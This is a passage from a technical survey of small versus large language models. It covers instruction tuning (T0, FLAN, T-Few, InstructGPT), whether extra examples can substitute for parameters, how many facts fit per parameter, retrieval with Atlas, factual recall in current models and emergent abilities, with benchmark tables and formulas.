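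The project sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups, such as summarisation, sentiment and paraphrase. It excluded four groups from training: entailment, working out what a word refers to, choosing the best ending for a text, and identifying word senses. T0 trained on 39 of the datasets. It had therefore not trained on any entailment dataset when it received Mia's pair with the question "Can we infer that 'Mia hates pie'?"

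The table gives accuracy on eight of the 11 held-out datasets. Each score is the median over all the prompts for that dataset. ANLI is a difficult entailment dataset in three parts, and in Story Cloze the model must choose the right ending to a short story.

| Dataset | Random guess | T5, 11 billion, before tuning | T0, 3 billion | T0, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 |
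| CB | 33.3 | 33.9 | 50.0 | 78.6 |
| ANLI, first part | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.7 | 44.7 |
| COPA | 50 | 55.0 | 74.9 | 90.8 |
| Story Cloze | 50 | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| WSC | 50 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 27.7 | 27.5 | 33.7 |

Before tuning, T5 was close to guessing on most of these tasks. The tuned 3-billion-parameter version beat the untuned 11-billion one on six of the eight, so on those six the extra training helped more than having nearly four times as many parameters. Size still mattered a great deal when both models had the same tuning. The larger T0 was 17 points ahead on RTE and almost 29 on CB, and the smaller one was at chance on ANLI and WinoGrande.

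Using more prompts per training dataset also raised the 11-billion-parameter model's score on CB. The model scored 50.9 with one prompt per dataset, 64.3 with an average of 5.7, and 78.6 with the full set of about eight.

### T0 against GPT-3

With neither model given any examples, T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 datasets with a sixteenth of the parameters. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) found in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* that adding examples to the prompt lowered T0's accuracy, probably because its training prompts never contained any.

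This makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it also tests GPT-3 without examples, its weakest setting, where it averages 15 points below its few-shot score on SuperGLUE. One of T0's nine successes is on WiC, where GPT-3 scored zero without examples. T0's 64.4 on WSC is no better than the score from giving the same answer to every question in the yes/no version of that task.

BigScience also left out LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. T0 got 18.7% right, and the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 got 72.5%. With GPT-3's prompt and version of the data, T0 still got only 40.5%. BigScience had reasons to omit the test, since the task is plain next-word prediction and over half of the test passages may have been in GPT-3's training text. Including it would still have changed the count from 9 of 11 to 9 of 12.

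GPT-3 is harder to match when its prompt includes examples. Liu and colleagues report that it then averages 66.6 on the held-out datasets. T0 averages 62.5 without examples, about four points lower. T0 still scores higher on RTE, with 81.2 against 72.9 for GPT-3 with 32 examples.

The choice of wording, on the other hand, favoured GPT-3, whose developers had tuned its one prompt per dataset. BigScience tried ten prompts for RTE on GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service. The published prompt scored 58.8, and the other nine had a median of 53.0, barely above chance. T0's 81.2 is a median over the same ten prompts, so someone who wrote a sensible question without tuning it would probably have found T0 much better at this task.

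### What "held out" rules out

Leaving out a whole group of datasets is stricter than leaving out only the dataset used for the test, because T0 cannot have learned patterns from one entailment dataset and applied them to another. But the groups are not clearly separated. Some question-answering datasets used in training may contain questions that amount to entailment, and nobody checked them one by one.

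Paraphrase is the obvious worry because two sentences are paraphrases if each entails the other. BigScience gave two reasons for keeping paraphrase datasets in the training. One of the researchers checked RTE and ANLI by hand and found almost no entailment pairs that were also paraphrases, and earlier work had shown that training on paraphrases first made a model worse at RTE. These are reasonable arguments that T0 did not directly copy answers. But it may still have learned a more general skill from paraphrase questions, that of comparing two texts and answering yes or no, which is much of what Mia's pair requires.

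Test questions could also have leaked through the pretraining text. BigScience searched that text for long matches with the test questions and found very few for CB and none for WinoGrande. For RTE, 5.2% of the statements to be judged appeared in the text, but most were short facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". HellaSwag had the most serious overlap, at 9%, yet T0 did badly on it, so leaked text is a poor explanation for T0's good scores.

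Further support comes from BIG-bench tasks that researchers had designed to be new, including logic puzzles and putting objects in order. On 13 of 14 such tasks, T0 or one of two versions trained on more datasets beat all of Google's baseline models, some of which were six times as large.

### FLAN and the small models that got worse

Google developed FLAN at about the same time, using almost the same method on a very different model. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* describes tuning a left-to-right language model with 137 billion parameters on datasets with ten prompts each. The researchers trained a separate model for each held-out group of datasets, and when they tested entailment, they also left the paraphrase datasets out of training. FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10, though these counts use the prompt that did best on development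 data.

The researchers then repeated the tuning with models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. They trained on about 40 tasks and tested on entailment, common-sense reasoning and factual questions without supporting text. Tuning clearly improved the two largest models' performance on these held-out tasks, but worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

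If this held generally, instruction tuning would be another ability that needs a very large model. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* suggests that learning 40 tasks may use up all of a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. But T0 improved at 11 billion parameters and even at 3 billion, so something other than parameter count must explain why the two experiments had different results.

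### Number of tasks, capacity and model type

The number of training tasks matters within a single series of models, though it seems unlikely to explain the difference between T0, which trained on 39 datasets, and the smaller FLAN models, which trained on about 40 tasks. Google's next collection, Flan 2022, has more than 1,800 tasks, and the T5 models tuned on it are called Flan-T5. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned five sizes of T5 on sets ranging from 8 tasks to the full collection, then tested them on the exam questions of MMLU, which the training did not include. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks.

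Only T5-Small, which has fewer than 100 million parameters, peaked before reaching the full set of tasks. T5-Base, which has about as many stored parameters as ALBERT, was still improving. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that 40 tasks exhaust the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters. The experiment does show a capacity limit on tasks that were part of the training, where scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined. The smaller models peaked earlier and lost more.

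The same work shows how much the details of training matter. Longpre and colleagues tuned one 3-billion-parameter T5 on several collections and compared the results on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. "With examples" means the prompt contained solved questions.

| Model and tuning data | Parameters | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, original FLAN data | 3 billion | 41.4 | 34.8 |
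| T5, extended T0 data | 3 billion | 46.1 | 34.1 |
| T5, Flan 2022 | 3 billion | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| T5, Flan 2022 without few-shot prompts | 3 billion | 47.3 | 38.7 |
| OPT-IML | 175 billion | 49.1 | 47.1 |

The capacity explanation doesn't easily account for the first row, where a model with well under 8 billion parameters learned from FLAN's own data and did far better than chance on unfamiliar questions. The last row is a version of Meta's OPT instruction-tuned on about 2,000 tasks. Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94% of these tasks are also in Flan 2022, yet the 3-billion-parameter T5 scored slightly higher than this model, which is 58 times its size. They suspect the prompts made the difference, because Flan 2022 mixes prompts with and without solved examples and varies their layout. The two models also differ in design and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show which of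 these differences mattered most.

BigScience attributed the disagreement with FLAN to the type of model, since T5 learned by filling gaps and FLAN's base model by predicting the next token. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) tested this in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* They pretrained six models on the same 168 billion tokens with similar compute, then tuned all of them on T0's training data. The encoder-decoders have more than twice as many parameters as the other models, but each token passes through only half of them. The table gives averages over T0's 11 held-out datasets, where guessing scores 41.7.

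| Context available for the input | Pretraining task | Parameters | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left side only | Next token | 4.8 billion | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Left side only | Filling gaps | 4.8 billion | not tested | 50.3 |
| Both sides | Next token | 4.8 billion | 41.8 | 54.0 |
| Both sides | Filling gaps | 4.8 billion | not tested | 55.2 |
| Both sides, encoder-decoder | Next token | 11 billion | 41.7 | 45.8 |
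| Both sides, encoder-decoder | Filling gaps | 11 billion | not tested | 60.6 |

T5's combination, in the last row, scored nine points above the GPT-style model in the first. Filling gaps slightly hurt the model that could use only the text to the left, so it was not an advantage by itself. The nine-point lead did not hold on a wider set of about 30 datasets with prompts in GPT-3's style, where the same two models scored 51.3 and 50.4.

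The first row matters most for the dispute with FLAN. A left-to-right model with 4.8 billion parameters gained nine points from the same tuning that made an 8-billion-parameter model worse in FLAN's experiment. Model type can therefore explain why T0 gained so much, but not why FLAN's small models got worse.

The tasks FLAN's researchers tested may be part of the answer. Two of their three held-out groups were factual questions and common-sense reasoning, and much of the latter consists of choosing how a text continues. Even at 137 billion parameters, tuning improved results on only three of seven common-sense and word-reference tasks, because an instruction adds little when the task is already ordinary text prediction. T0 has the same weakness, and its score on HellaSwag rose from 33.7 to 57.9 when BigScience removed the instructions. A test made up largely of such tasks could hide a gain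 on entailment, though no published breakdown for the small FLAN models confirms this. The variety of the prompts may also have contributed.

### Instruction tuning at 100 million parameters

The gains do seem to shrink in very small models, whatever went wrong at 8 billion parameters. In *CLASS-IT*, Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025) tried instruction tuning on two left-to-right models with 100 and 140 million parameters. They followed the rules of the BabyLM Challenge, which limits the training text to 100 million words, about as much language as a ten-year-old has heard. The tuning data were telephone conversations and simple questions and answers that a larger model had written about Wikipedia articles.

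On each of several GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, at least one instruction-tuned version beat the original model after further fine-tuning on that task. The differences were small, though, and no version was better on every task. Each model had five tuned versions, so some of these wins could be luck. Without further fine-tuning, instruction tuning had no clear benefit. Capone and colleagues suggest that it shifted such small models towards conversation and factual answers at the expense of their general grasp of language.

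This can't be attributed to parameter count alone, because these models were trained on only about 730 million words, in eight passes through a small collection of text, while T5 was pretrained on a trillion tokens. T5-Small also stopped improving early despite having far more training, which makes a limit somewhere around 100 million parameters plausible for this method, but the two experiments used different tasks and tests.

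### T-Few adds examples again

T0 cannot learn from examples in its prompt, but it can still be fine-tuned on them. Liu and colleagues developed T-Few, which takes T0, already instruction-tuned, and fine-tunes it on a few examples. The method leaves T0's 11 billion parameters unchanged and trains about a million new ones.

The new parameters are vectors that rescale numbers inside the model. In attention, every token has a value, which contains information for other tokens, and a key, which determines how much of that information they receive. T-Few multiplies the keys and values by learned vectors, one number at a time, and does the same in the middle of each feed-forward block. For example, if a token's value is (2, −1, 4) and the learned vector is (1.5, 1, 0), the result is (3, −1, 0). (Real vectors are much longer.) All the learned vectors start as ones, so at first the model behaves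 exactly like T0.

Liu and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter T0 to compare this method with nine other ways of training a small number of parameters. Only this method beat fine-tuning the whole model, with an average score of 64.6 against 63.3. Training the vectors on T0's original tasks before the new task raised the average to 65.8.

T-Few also adds two terms to the usual training loss, which rewards only the correct answer. One is much like ADAPET's penalty on wrong answers: the average of −ln(1 − p) over their tokens, where p is a token's probability. The other corrects for length. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. T-Few instead uses the average logarithm over the T tokens of an answer y,

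β(y) = (1/T) Σ ln p(yₜ),

and adds the loss

−ln [exp β(y*) / Σ exp β(y)],

where y* is the correct answer and the sum runs over all the options.

Suppose a COPA question has a correct answer of three tokens, each with probability 0.4, and a wrong answer of one token with probability 0.1 (invented numbers again). The plain product for the correct answer is 0.064, so the wrong answer would score higher. Averaging per token gives 0.4 against 0.1, so the correct answer's share is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. The three losses are 0.92 for the correct answer, 0.11 for the wrong one and 0.22 for the length-corrected comparison. T-Few adds them without weights, since choosing weights would take labelled data that a few-shot learner would not have.

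For the same reason, every task uses the same training settings of 1,000 steps with eight examples per step. Liu and colleagues used as many labelled examples as GPT-3 had, between 20 and 70 depending on the dataset, and took the median result over five different sets of examples. T-Few averaged 72.4% on T0's held-out datasets, against 66.6% for GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. Without examples, T5 averages 43.2% on these datasets before instruction tuning and T0 averages 62.5%, so instruction tuning added about 19 points and T-Few about 10 more. Liu and colleagues give T0 a higher average, 66.9%, apparently because they counted the three parts of ANLI as one dataset when calculating it.

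T-Few's lead over GPT-3 is open to the kind of criticism Perez and colleagues made, because Liu and colleagues chose the vectors and the loss terms by their results on these same datasets, although with the smaller T0. RAFT is a cleaner test because its test labels are hidden. T-Few scored 75.8% there, 13 points above GPT-3, six above PET and two above non-expert humans. The recipe still varied slightly between RAFT tasks. For the banking queries, which have 77 categories, Liu and colleagues switched off the loss on wrong answers to save memory and listed all the categories in the input.

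T-Few needs far less compute per answer than GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. It outperformed PET, but it used a larger model. T-Few's base model, T0, has 49 times as many stored parameters as ALBERT, which PET used, though it needs only about 2.3 times as much computation per token. All of T-Few's tests involved choosing between given answers, so they don't measure how well it writes.

### InstructGPT and the preferences of raters

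OpenAI's work on InstructGPT focused mainly on writing. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and hired about 40 contractors to produce training data. The contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, which the models learned to imitate, and ranked several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. A separate model learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the reward for a last stage of training by trial and error.

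Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. The two models have the same basic design. A second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers and were very different from SuperGLUE tasks. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or ideas, and only 3.5% were classification. This explains why tuning on reworded benchmarks was a poor substitute. When Ouyang and colleagues tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the data behind FLAN and T0, it did about as well as the original GPT-3 with a good prompt. Raters preferred InstructGPT of the same size to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Tuning in advance evidently helps most when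 the later task resembles the training tasks, and this holds for both writing and entailment.

A preference also measures only part of what a model can do. An untuned GPT-3 may respond to a request by writing more requests, and almost any direct answer is better than that. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size, while the larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3 models of their sizes.

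*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports a simple task on which size mattered far more than tuning. The model had to follow an instruction to remove offensive words from a sentence. GPT-3 succeeded 1.1% of the time with about 1.3 billion parameters and 38.5% with 175 billion. InstructGPT succeeded 2.5% and 35.6% of the time at the same sizes.

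## Extra examples against extra parameters, task by task

Extra training examples improve performance on some tasks, but on others little helps except a larger model. Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021) measured both effects in *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* by fine-tuning models of four sizes on four different numbers of examples. On tasks that supply a text to read, a model with 800 million parameters outperformed GPT-3 after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples. On factual questions with no text, it was still far behind GPT-3 even with 2,048 examples.

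### Four model sizes and four numbers of examples

The models were four versions of T5, with 77 million, 250 million, 800 million and 3 billion parameters. Google had pretrained them only to fill gaps in web text. Kirstain and colleagues chose 12 datasets in four formats. In classification tasks, such as RTE and BoolQ, the model reads a text and picks a label. In reading tasks, it finds the answer to a question in a passage. Multiple-choice tasks list the possible answers but include no passage. Closed-book questions, such as those in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, come without a passage or a list of possible answers.

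For each dataset, they fine-tuned every model on 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 examples. They drew five sets of examples at each size and tried eight combinations of training settings, for a total of 12 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 8 = 7,680 trained models. They held back a quarter of the examples to choose the settings, so a model "with 32 examples" trained on 24 of them. This avoids most of the hidden tuning that Perez and colleagues criticised, although the prompt wordings came from earlier papers. Each prompt ended with a gap, to match T5's pretraining.

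The table shows two of the 12 datasets. The BoolQ figures are accuracies, and the TriviaQA figures are F1 scores, which here measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

| Parameters | BoolQ, 32 examples | 128 | 512 | 2,048 | TriviaQA, 32 examples | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 57.3 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 64.9 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
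| 250 million | 58.8 | 58.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| 800 million | 65.0 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 85.4 | 17.7 | 17.4 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| 3 billion | 76.5 | 83.0 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 26.2 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 25.2 |

On BoolQ, the 800-million-parameter model does about as well as the 3-billion one if it has four times as many examples. The same is roughly true of the nine datasets that are not closed-book. On average, the smaller model with 128 examples was 2.5 points ahead of the larger one with 32, and at the next two levels it was less than a point behind. The smallest model, however, needed 2,048 examples to beat the 62.3 that always giving the same answer would score on BoolQ.

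On TriviaQA, each larger model does much better than the one before, and the number of examples hardly matters.

Kirstain and colleagues summarised each dataset by fitting a straight line to its 16 scores:

y = α_m x_m + α_d x_d + b.

Here y is the score, x_m runs from 1 for the smallest model to 4 for the largest, and x_d runs from 1 for 32 examples to 4 for 2,048. The coefficient α_m is therefore the average gain from one step up in size, and α_d is the average gain from one step up in examples. The relative importance of parameters is

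I_m = |α_m| / (|α_m| + |α_d|).

In the table, BoolQ scores rise by 8.4 points per step in model size and 4.4 per step in examples, so I_m is 0.66. TriviaQA scores rise by 7.1 points per step in model size and almost zero per step in examples, so I_m is above 0.99. Most of the other datasets fall between 0.4 and 0.7, while all the closed-book ones are at 0.9 or higher. The exact values depend on how large the steps are, which is fourfold for examples and three- to fourfold for parameters. But I_m for TriviaQA would be close to 1 with any steps, because the examples added almost nothing.

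### The 800-million-parameter model against GPT-3

The next table compares the 800-million-parameter T5 with GPT-3, which had up to 64 examples in its prompt. In SQuAD 2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage. Some SQuAD 2 questions have no answer in the passage, and many DROP questions require arithmetic. The scores for the last two datasets count only exact matches, so they are lower than F1 scores.

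| Model and examples | RTE | BoolQ | SQuAD 2 | DROP | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 32 | 68.2 | 65.0 | 39.4 | 23.8 | 5.1 | 12.0 |
| T5, 128 | 72.9 | 77.0 | 55.3 | 26.5 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| T5, 512 | 79.1 | 82.5 | 70.5 | 31.2 | 5.6 | 12.1 |
| T5, 2,048 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 78.9 | 37.7 | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3, up to 64 | 72.9 | 77.5 | 69.8 | 36.5 | 29.9 | 71.2 |

With 128 examples, T5 matches GPT-3 on RTE and nearly matches it on BoolQ. With 512, it beats GPT-3 on both and on SQuAD 2, and with 2,048 it also beats GPT-3 on DROP. Kirstain and colleagues estimate that one person can write about 480 reading questions in an eight-hour day, so for many practical tasks, collecting more examples is a cheap alternative to using a model more than 200 times larger.

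This result differs from PET's. With 32 examples, T5 trails GPT-3 on all six datasets, so here the extra examples do substitute for parameters. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on 512 examples might well have raised its scores too.

T5's TriviaQA score stays near 12, while GPT-3's is 71.2. The difference in parameter count may not explain the whole gap, because GPT-3 also used more than a hundred times as much training compute, assuming this version of T5 saw a trillion tokens like the original. Comparisons among the four T5 models have the same problem on a smaller scale, since the larger ones also took more compute to train.

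### The same questions in three formats

The 12 datasets differ in more than format, so Kirstain and colleagues also asked the same questions from Natural Questions in three ways: with a passage containing the answer, with a list of possible answers, or with neither. They kept only questions whose answer is a name, date or similar item, and took the wrong options from items of the same type in the passage. All scores are F1.

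| Parameters | Passage, 32 examples | Passage, 2,048 | Answer choices, 32 | Answer choices, 2,048 | Neither, 32 | Neither, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 47.6 | 58.7 | 14.5 | 52.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 250 million | 60.5 | 74.4 | 39.9 | 58.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| 800 million | 64.6 | 79.4 | 55.2 | 70.3 | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| 3 billion | 77.1 | 82.0 | 64.2 | 75.4 | 14.7 | 17.5 |

When questions come with a passage or answer choices, more examples help models of every size, and a small model with many examples can outscore a larger one with few. The best closed-book score, with neither a passage nor answer choices, is 17.5, well below what the smallest model reaches with a passage and 32 examples. Closed-book scores rise by two or three points with more examples, but Kirstain and colleagues attribute this to repeated answers, since 11.7% of the test answers also appear among the 2,048 training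 examples.

The reverse conversion removed the answer choices from the three multiple-choice datasets. The program still picked the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, but the options no longer appeared in the model's input. This change alone made extra examples nearly useless.

Their explanation is that examples can teach a way of answering but not the facts. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Micronesia?" and the options are Rome, Tokyo, Yaren and Palikir. A model can rule out Rome and Tokyo, which it has seen in connection with other countries, and guess between the other two. Elimination works for any question of this kind, so a model can learn it from a few hundred examples. Without the options, the model needs to have stored the answer, Palikir, which training on other questions will not supply.

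This also explains why PET did so well on SuperGLUE, which does little to test stored facts. Rewording a task can help a model use what it has stored, but only added information, such as a passage, can supply facts it lacks.

### How many facts fit into a parameter

If this explanation is right, parameter count should limit how many facts a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this limit in *Physics of Language Models* using invented facts. A program wrote biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. It chose each person's date of birth, birthplace, university, subject and employer at random, so no model could guess these facts or infer one from another.

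Random facts also have an exact information content, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. There were 67,200 possible dates of birth, so a date takes 16.0 bits. A birthplace (one of 200) takes 7.6 bits, a university (one of 300) 8.2, a subject (one of 100) 6.6 and an employer (one of 263) 8.0. The facts about each person, excluding the name, therefore take about 47 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on these biographies, then used how accurately each model reproduced the facts to calculate the least information it must have stored. Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter, which works out to roughly 23 parameters per person. The models could also use these facts to answer questions, so they had not just memorised sentences.

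The limit is the same for common and rare facts only if training repeats both often enough. Models needed 1,000 appearances of each fact to store 2 bits per parameter, and with 100 appearances they stored only 1 bit. When seven eighths of the training text was useless, they stored only a twentieth as much from facts that appeared 100 times. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced this loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Site names on web pages may help real models in the same way.

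Other methods give different estimates. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a newer one of 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. Either figure shows why fine-tuning did so little for T5 on TriviaQA. At 2 bits per parameter, the 800-million-parameter model can store 1.6 billion bits. If a trivia answer contains 20 bits, then 2,048 examples contain about 41,000 bits, and hardly any of them concern the test questions.

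The same arithmetic suggests that capacity rarely limits how many facts a large model learns. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. GPT-3 has 25 times as many parameters, yet it missed over a quarter of the TriviaQA questions, probably because many of the facts appeared too rarely in its training text. LLaMA-13B's longer training may also explain why it slightly outscored GPT-3 on Natural Questions.

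### Supplying the facts as text

A small model that lacks facts should do much better if it can look them up. *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) adds a retriever, a much smaller model, to the 11-billion-parameter T5. The retriever turns the question and every passage in a collection of Wikipedia articles and web pages into vectors, then fetches the passages whose vectors have the largest dot products with the question's vector. T5 processes each of these passages together with the question, then writes a single answer based on all of them. During pretraining, the retriever learns to score passages higher if they make T5 more likely to produce the correct text.

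After fine-tuning on 64 examples, Atlas correctly answered 42.4% of Natural Questions and 84.7% of TriviaQA. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored 39.6% and 81.4% with examples in its prompt. Atlas had the advantage of fine-tuning, but that had barely helped T5 on closed-book questions, so most of Atlas's lead probably came from retrieval.

Izacard and colleagues tested more directly whether the answers came from the passages. They collected questions whose answer changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which football club Theo Walcott played for. They fine-tuned Atlas and an ordinary 11-billion-parameter T5 on 248 of these questions with the 2017 answers. With Wikipedia from 2017, Atlas got 57.7% of the test questions right, against 12.1% for T5. When they swapped in Wikipedia from 2020 without further training, Atlas gave the 2020 answer 53.1% of the time,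 and T5 did so about 3%.

Model size still affected how well Atlas used the retrieved passages. Going from 3 to 11 billion parameters added 3.7 points on Natural Questions with 64 examples, but only 0.6 with the full training set. Retrieval also helped less on MMLU's exam questions, where many answers cannot simply be looked up. With five examples per subject, Atlas scored 47.9%, four points above GPT-3 but almost 20 below Chinchilla.

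The facts still took up space. Atlas's full index of vectors needed 587 GB of graphics memory, while 11 billion parameters need 22 GB at two bytes each. Compression reduced the index to about 50 GB with little loss of accuracy. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) argues that any claim about retrieval replacing model size should account for this memory and for the computation needed to process the extra text.

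### Which models gain most from retrieval

More recent studies disagree about how well small models use retrieved text. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), retrieval raised the score of Gemma 4, a relatively small Google model, from 34.7 to about 49 on 250 questions about nuclear fusion. It did little for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4, which could presumably answer more of the questions without it. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a passage containing the answer likewise multiplied accuracy by 2.4 for the smallest of three models and by 1.9 for the largest, although a low starting score is easier to double.

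*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports much worse results. It tested models on questions they could not answer unaided, this time with a passage containing the answer. A 7-billion-parameter model got only 14.6% right, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 10.0%, and a 360-million-parameter model got none. The 77-million-parameter T5 had an F1 of 47.6 on Natural Questions with a passage. The two results are not directly comparable, since the 2026 test counts only exact matches on questions that a model has already failed. But Kirstain and colleagues had also fine-tuned T5 to answer from passages, and their results suggest that a small model can learn this kind of skill from examples.

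Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, may have found another reason for the disagreement. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and varied how much text was used for pretraining and how much was available for retrieval. Retrieval increased the probability of the correct answer most in small models with little pretraining, but on most of the multiple-choice tests it improved accuracy more in larger models with more pretraining. A retrieved passage can make the right answer more probable without making it more probable than the wrong ones, so which models seem to benefit most can depend on the measure.

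Retrieving text from the models' pretraining data still gave 72 to 92% of the benefit of retrieving new text. Much of what retrieval supplies is therefore information from pretraining that a model has not stored or cannot recall.

### Factual recall in current models

Recalling facts without retrieval still depends strongly on size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions, ranging from well-known facts to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in size, and size alone accounted for 91% of the variation.

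Newer models did not clearly know more than older ones of the same size. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require more reasoning, accuracy rose by about 2 points a month. Recent training methods have apparently improved small models' reasoning much more than their factual knowledge. This is compatible with LLaMA-13B's success against the undertrained GPT-3, because Li's data begin after developers had moved to much longer training.

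Li's results also help to separate the effect of parameter count from that of computation, which was not possible with the T5 and GPT-3 series. For factual recall, storage capacity seems to matter more than computation per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters. Among 41 such models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in recall, and the number in use for each token explained 41%. Allen-Zhu and Li had found something similar in their controlled setting, where a model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but an ordinary model with the same total stored only 1.3 times as much information.

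Li's method partly builds in the link with size, however. To sort the questions by difficulty, Li used six models of increasing size, and dropped questions that a smaller one got right and a larger one got wrong. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found the same trend without this kind of selection. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average quality on a scale from 0 to 1 followed

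quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. According to this formula, having ten times as many works on a topic helps about as much as doubling the size of the model.

Even very large models are weak on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million published works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The formula implies that raising the second score to 0.90 would take tens of trillions of parameters, though that is far outside the range of the data. The formula explains only 60% of the variation between models and topics, and references are only one kind of fact. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) found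 a similarly wide gap on obscure subjects with conflicting accounts. Open models with under 10 billion parameters gave a complete answer 5% of the time on average, while the best one with over a trillion did so 52% of the time.

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the preceding text from the article, and as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The strongest models, including GPT-5, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer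 immediately.

When these models wrote out their reasoning first, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not otherwise recall, and only 5 to 20% of those they had not stored. Some of that 5 to 20% may have been good guesses, or facts that the storage test had missed.

The form of the question also affected recall, though its exact phrasing did not. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. When answer choices were given, reversed questions were no harder. The choices in the Natural Questions experiment may therefore have helped T5 recognise stored answers as well as rule out wrong ones. Better ways of asking can still help the largest models recall many facts. A model with 1 billion parameters has far fewer facts to recall this way, so it depends much more on retrieved text.

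## Whether some abilities need a minimum size

A model needs parameters to store facts. Some researchers have made the stronger claim that models below a certain size completely lack skills such as arithmetic and reasoning, which appear abruptly in larger models. These thresholds depend on how researchers score the answers, how long they train the model and whether they fine-tune it, and some have fallen a long way since 2022. If the thresholds were fixed, neither rewording nor extra examples could help a small model with some tasks.

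### Abilities that appear abruptly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rise well above it, so nobody could have predicted the rise from the smaller models' scores. The paper collects dozens of examples from earlier work.

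On a BIG-bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest, with 70 to 280 billion, did much better.

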